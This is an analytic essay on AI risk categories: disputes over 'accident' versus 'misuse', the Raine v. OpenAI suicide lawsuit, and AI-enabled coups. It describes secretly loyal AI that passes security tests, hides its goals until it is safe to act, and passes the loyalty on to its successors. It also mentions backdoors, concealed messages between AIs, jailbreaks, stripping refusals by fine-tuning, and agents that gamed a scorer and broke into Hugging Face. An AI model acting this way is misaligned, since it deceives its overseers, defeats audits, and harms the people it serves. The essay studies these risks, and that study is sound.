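*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply, disputes the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so an aligned AI might handle hard problems better and give people more effective control over their situation. It also suggests that society could deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge, and rates them about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

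That is a good answer if the AI serves everyone, but less so if it serves only the firms and governments that own it. It is also unclear whether giving each person an aligned AI representative would be enough. One of the paper's authors doubts that such representatives could always solve collective action problems, but is not certain. That depends on whether these problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together, a question Critch and Christiano had also left unsettled.

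Another objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is somewhat unfair, since they do ask whether people would notice and resist, and argue that companies would use their wealth against regulation and that AI policing could stop protests before they grew. But much of that argument concerns a late stage, when the state hardly needs its citizens. Resistance could come much earlier, while strikes and elections still work. Jedlička takes little comfort from this, because he expects that anticipation of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

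A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* called the process a problem but not an existential threat by itself. The commenter argued, as a technicality, that humanity's potential would still count as fulfilled if a billionaire took over the Earth and killed almost everyone else.

### The argument over "accident" and "misuse"

Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, had already criticized these terms in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He thinks that most existential risk (x-risk) from AI is structural, like climate change. To him, "misuse" suggests a supervillain, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. But many people will accept some risk to the world for a large personal benefit, and he thinks calling the result an "accident" understates their responsibility. He later explained that he mainly objects to treating the two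 words as the only options. He recommends *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* as a primer, although it warns against estimating what proportion of the risk is structural.

Many of the replies were about what "accident" means. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people often get blamed for accidents. Someone who shuts his eyes at the wheel for a dare and drives into a shop has had an accident, and the US presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, who later led the work on DeepMind's four risk areas, thought "structural" was the word that excused people. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents and people blame Boeing for them, whereas a "structural" problem sounds like nobody's fault. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that without the structural framing, people would think developers only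 needed to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives pushing them to be less careful.

A fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car supports both of them. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. The incentives were bad, but the engineers also made a choice, and one commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* found it hard to believe they hadn't realised that switching off the braking would make the car less safe.

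Another comment there uses a finer scale from the law. It runs from intent, through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of harm) and negligence (a chance the person should have known about), to accident (harm the person couldn't have been expected to foresee). If the hundred firms understand their situation, each knowingly causes the others a total loss of 19.8, which is oblique intent. The scale therefore describes blame much better than a choice between misuse and accident. But it doesn't identify a remedy, because stopping one guilty firm would leave the other 99 almost as badly off.

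Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, defended the idea behind the two words. He argued that when an AI does something terrible, its developers either intended it or didn't. He would count the case of a would-be dictator who fails to align his AI as an accident, because the dictator's goals make no difference if he can't get the AI to pursue them. He also opposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness", since researchers who don't feel reckless would assume that the warning wasn't about them. Krueger asked whether "intended" meant that the developers sought the outcome or only that they could have predicted it, and the same question makes Bob's case difficult.

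Byrnes wanted to keep some such distinction because newcomers often assume that AI risk means people using AI to kill, even after he repeatedly explains that he means an AI doing what nobody wanted. But he agreed that accident and misuse don't cover every existential risk. In his example, two countries are at war, and each has a powerful AI. The generals on both sides want their AI to win even if it kills enemy civilians and bystanders. The AIs do as they are told, and between them they kill everyone. Byrnes didn't count this as an accident, because each AI did what its side wanted. He didn't count it as misuse either, though the generals meant to harm people.

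Byrnes still thought there was a "pretty solid" line between an AI that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does what they never wanted. Krueger objected that it would be odd to say the designers in the war had intended human extinction. Byrnes considered such cases exceptions that can usually be set aside, and said that an AI that seeks power and kills everyone is clearly doing something its designers never wanted.

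Krueger and Byrnes can both be right, because Krueger was judging the final outcome and Byrnes was judging what each AI did. The AIs in the war obeyed their orders, yet nobody got what they wanted. The same happened with the hundred firms, but the war might have been easier to prevent. No single firm could have done much for the others, whereas some people might have survived the war if one government had ordered its AI to spare civilians. In that case, the war would not count as a structural risk under DeepMind's test, even though neither AI was misaligned with the people giving it orders.

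## When the AI obeys: a wrongful-death lawsuit and a seizure of power

The AIs in Byrnes's war killed people by doing what their generals wanted. An AI might also harm the person it is talking to while behaving as its developer designed it to. The parents of a California teenager allege that this happened with ChatGPT.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death and unsafe product design. They allege that the chatbot encouraged and assisted him, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law Project, a legal group that represents people harmed by technology products. Fortune (2025) reported a further claim that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious the conversations were but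 did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, accuses OpenAI of rushing a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win the AI race.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI argued that, to the extent that the death had any "cause", it was at least partly Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology*). OpenAI's terms of use prohibit asking the chatbot for advice about self-harm. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company also told the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described risk factors going back years before he first used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation*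 (2025), OpenAI objects that the family quoted the chats selectively.

In remarks quoted by Futurism, Edelson replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". He said the company had twice changed its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, so that ChatGPT had to discuss self-harm.

In its filing, OpenAI counts any use that breaks the company's rules as misuse, whereas most writing on AI risk reserves the word for deliberate harm. By OpenAI's definition, a user in distress can commit misuse by raising a forbidden subject. The rules are also only one record of what OpenAI wanted. If Edelson is right about the Model Spec, the company forbade users to raise the subject and also told its model how to respond when they did. It could consistently do both, since refusing to talk to someone in distress may be dangerous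 too. But if OpenAI wrote instructions for such conversations, it can hardly claim it couldn't foresee them.

OpenAI says the user broke the rules, and Edelson says the product worked as built. Neither account gives ChatGPT any aims of its own. A third possibility is that OpenAI wanted the model to steer him towards help, but training gave it a stronger tendency to agree with him. The model would then be misaligned with its developer. Lawyers for other families suing OpenAI complain of "heightened sycophancy", meaning that the chatbot mirrors and affirms what users feel, but they describe it as a design choice.

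The court has not settled any of this. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge coordinated the Raines' suit with eleven others in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a move OpenAI had supported and the Raines had opposed. The order also paused all twelve cases until a new judge took them over. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that families in San Francisco were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

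### Who absorbs the blame

Under product law, a harm can involve both misuse by the customer and a fault in the product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, lists foreseeable misuse among the things courts already consider when they judge a design, along with warnings, defaults and safeguards. Under California's standard jury instructions, a manufacturer escapes liability because of misuse only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and was therefore the sole cause of the harm.

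It is still uncertain how far this law applies to chatbots. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that this argument will decide the litigation if a court accepts it, because product liability covers products, not services. In a similar case against Character.AI, a court treated the company's chatbot as a product because the complaint was about specific design features. Edelson's word "programmed" is also loose, because nobody can trace a particular answer from a language model to a particular line of programming. A jury could more easily judge decisions that people at OpenAI certainly made, such as what the system should do after it detects a crisis.

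Scholars who study technology along with the people and institutions around it have long been suspicious of blaming the user. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure he or she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its maker. The Uber crash fits this description fairly well. Despite the disabled braking, prosecutors charged only the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

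Elish was writing about operators, whose job includes supervising the machine. A teenage customer has no such duty and even less control. But Elish warns only that blame tends to fall on the nearest person. That person may still be at fault, as the driver's phone illustrates.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020), Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe also draw on real incidents to argue that AI researchers define failure too narrowly when they define it as a departure from what the designer intended. They want to include the setting in which people use the system, much as safety engineers treat safety as a property of a whole system rather than of one component. By the Raines' account, one component worked, because OpenAI's software detected the danger, but the system lacked an effective response, perhaps messaging a parent or having a person step in.

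OpenAI has since moved in that direction. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes parental controls that send safety notifications to parents, and a planned feature that lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to alert. Neither measure screens out bad users or changes the model's goals, so a developer who thought only in terms of misuse and misalignment might not have looked for them. A single company designed most of the system, so there is less reason to worry here that spreading safety across the whole system will leave nobody responsible, which was Shah's complaint about the word "structural".

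### Seizing power with obedient AI

The developer in the Raine case denies wanting the harm. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider cases where the people in charge of an AI want to use it to take over a country. Coups have always needed many people to seize buildings and carry out orders afterwards, and those people can refuse. AI that can replace them removes this obstacle. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to power.

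On the first route, a head of state or military commander replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader alone. The leader doesn't need hacking or deception if the law lets them decide whom the systems obey. On the second route, the head of an AI project builds systems with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person. Military robots with this loyalty could pass every security test, enter service and later carry out a coup. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to them. On the third route, a few people in a company or government keep the most capable AI for themselves. This gives them the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers that nobody else can match, and they use it to gain power until they can take full control.

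A secretly loyal AI is intent-aligned, in Christiano's sense, with the person who planted the loyalty. To the army that bought the robots, it looks like the misaligned AI that safety researchers fear, which hides its goals during testing and acts on them once it can do so safely. The generals could study the robots' behaviour for years without learning whether the goal came from a chief executive or from an accident of training. It is correct to say both that the AI is misaligned with the army and that the chief executive misused it.

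### When the developer is the culprit

If the whole leadership of an AI company backs the coup, the coup falls into none of DeepMind's four areas. It is not misuse, because DeepMind's definition requires that the harm be against the developer's intent, and here the developer intends it. It isn't misalignment either, since that definition contains the same condition. The AI understands what it is doing, which rules out a mistake, and the harm is not structural if the chief executive could have prevented it by dropping the plan.

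If the chief executive hides the plan from the board, and "the developer" means the company acting through its proper procedures, the coup is both misuse and misalignment. It is misuse because a person is using the AI against the company's intent, and misalignment because the AI knowingly acts against that intent. If the board is told, neither label applies, even though the AI behaves the same way.

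The condition causes few problems in a plan for developers who want to prevent harm, but it doesn't work in a general definition, and the easiest fix is to drop it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung omit it and count designers among the people who may misuse an AI, either by building it to serve their own ends or by altering a safe system later.

The repair leaves a practical problem because the developer normally runs the safeguards against misuse. A chief executive planning a coup could vet the users, write the refusal rules and read the monitoring reports. Davidson and colleagues therefore also recommend measures that involve outsiders. They want auditors to check for secret loyalties, several independent parties to have access to the best systems, and governments to buy critical AI from more than one supplier.

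A developer can also tell its AI to refuse the developer's own requests. Anthropic does so explicitly in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how it wants its model Claude to behave. Claude is to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should withdraw its help, but it should still not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, also includes some rules that no message the model receives in use can override, even one from OpenAI, though this protection is more general.

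Such a rule would make a coup harder for an employee who could use the finished model but not retrain it. It protects much less against whoever controls the training, because they can produce a version without the rule. Anthropic's document covers its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. An outsider who wanted to rely on the rule would need to check the models the company uses internally.

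### Aligned with whom?

The philosopher Iason Gabriel separated several of these questions in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). An AI might follow a person's instructions, their intentions, or the preferences their behaviour reveals. It might instead follow the preferences they would have if better informed, serve their interests, or act on moral values. These can conflict even when only one person is involved. A chatbot that goes along with a distressed user may follow his instructions but serve his interests badly, and Gabriel's distinctions let us say so without deciding whether he misused the chatbot.

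When many people are involved, Gabriel thinks researchers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to find the one true morality and build it in. A secret loyalty clearly fails that test, since it works only as long as the others don't know about it.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, borrows economists' framework for delegation, in which a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent to act for them. LaCroix divides misalignment into three parts. The first concerns objectives, because the goal set for the system may be a poor stand-in for what its principals want. The second concerns information, because the principals may be unable to see or check what the system does. The third concerns the principals themselves, who include developers and users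 but also the people the system affects, and who may want different things. Fixing one part doesn't fix the others, so a system can perform almost perfectly and transparently for one group at the expense of another.

The scheme separates two of the coup routes. AI soldiers openly loyal to a president have the objective he wanted and hide nothing from him, so the only misalignment is with the other principals, the citizens. Secret loyalty adds a failure of information. One version of this is what economists call adverse selection, where the principal can't fully assess the agent's characteristics before hiring it. An army buying robots is in that position. In the Raine case, the family's claim about engagement concerns both the objective and whose interests OpenAI put first.

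LaCroix concludes that institutions have to manage misalignment continuously, by deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what tradeoffs. That seems right for coups, since no improvement in an AI's obedience would prevent them. But if everyone affected counts as a principal under LaCroix's broad scheme, then a chatbot that obediently helps a poisoner is misaligned with the victim, and nearly all misuse becomes a kind of misalignment. The scheme can still distinguish this case from one where the AI ignored its user, but only by specifying which principal the AI failed.

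### Ngo's coalitions and the alignment tradeoff

Richard Ngo would stop using the distinction between misalignment and misuse. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research he did at OpenAI, he argues that the distinction made more sense when AI systems were tools. As they become agents, misusing one means telling it to pursue a goal autonomously. After that instruction, the process looks much the same as if the AI had chosen the goal itself, and Ngo doubts that how the process starts is the best basis for sorting threats.

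He supports this by pairing technical problems in misalignment with similar ones in misuse. Developers monitor models to catch misalignment and users to catch misuse, using many of the same tools. An AI that only pretends to be aligned may suddenly change its behaviour on certain inputs, and so may one in which somebody has planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. AI systems might send each other concealed messages that cause bad behaviour, much as a human jailbreaks a model by using a cleverly worded request to get round its safeguards.

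Ngo also thinks the two categories are too broad for policy. If terrorists are the main danger with biological weapons, the case against releasing powerful models openly is strong. But most of the worst biological weapons have probably come from states, which will have the AI anyway. In that case, open models might help everyone else defend themselves. Misalignment varies as much, since a rogue AI on a single server is a different threat from one deployed throughout a major military.

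Ngo replaces the distinction with the idea of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that is trying to grab power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking companies would qualify. Either the humans or the AIs may be in charge, and nobody may know which. He thinks most technical and policy work can proceed without finding out.

This suits the coup well. Citizens facing an army of robots need to stop it whoever gave the order, and an audit for planted loyalties might also find goals that arose by accident. But while a developer normally wants to find an accidental goal in its model, if its chief executive planted a loyalty, the person who commissions the audit may be trying to hide it. The auditor has to know this is possible before deciding whose data to trust.

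The term also covers less than the two it would replace. ChatGPT was not trying to gain power over Adam Raine. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly trying to satisfy or fool a scorer, so "a coalition grabbing power" describes them poorly. Ngo offered the proposal as a provocation and said he had no clear classification of coalitions, so it may be unfair to expect it to handle every case.

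Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung need to distinguish misalignment from misuse because their main claim is that reducing one danger can increase the other. They begin with an apparent dilemma about AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work. If it is misaligned, it may take power from humanity, since power is useful for almost any goal. If it is aligned with a few people, they may use it to dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the dilemma can be escaped because alignment comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to seize power but still be a poor tool for a dictator. They warn that an AI might also be obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic act but still be inclined to take over.

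The paper calls an AI statically aligned if its goals match a person's now, and dynamically aligned if they continue to match as the person's goals change. If someone plotting to seize power revises the plan, an AI that is only statically aligned may keep working on the old one. A long campaign for power therefore calls for dynamic alignment, which an honest owner would usually want too.

The paper then examines whether present techniques make misuse easier. Developers commonly train models on ratings from humans or another AI to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to someone with bad aims. Harmlessness training counters this by teaching the model to refuse, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them. A second technique, representation engineering, alters a model's internal activity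 to make it, for example, more honest or less inclined to seek power. The same method can also make a model less honest or more inclined to seek power.

These techniques require different levels of access. Anyone who can chat with a model can try to jailbreak it, but retraining it requires the developer's permission or a copy of the model's files, and altering its internal activity generally requires the files. People inside the company have all of this access, so the tradeoff is most severe in their case.

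The authors concede that an AI aligned with every being whose interests count morally would, in principle, avoid the tradeoff, but the techniques for aligning an AI with everyone also work for aligning it with one person. They also suggest research on AI with limited goals, or AI that follows learned habits instead of making long plans, either of which might reduce the danger of a takeover without making the AI more useful to a dictator. Beyond alignment, they recommend making models harder to manipulate, containing models that may be misaligned and, above all, good governance.

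Ngo could accept nearly all of this and describe it as a question of who leads the coalition. But a company has to ask that question when it decides whether to make its models more obedient. More obedience would probably have spared Hugging Face, but it would also give a chief executive planning a coup a more dependable army.
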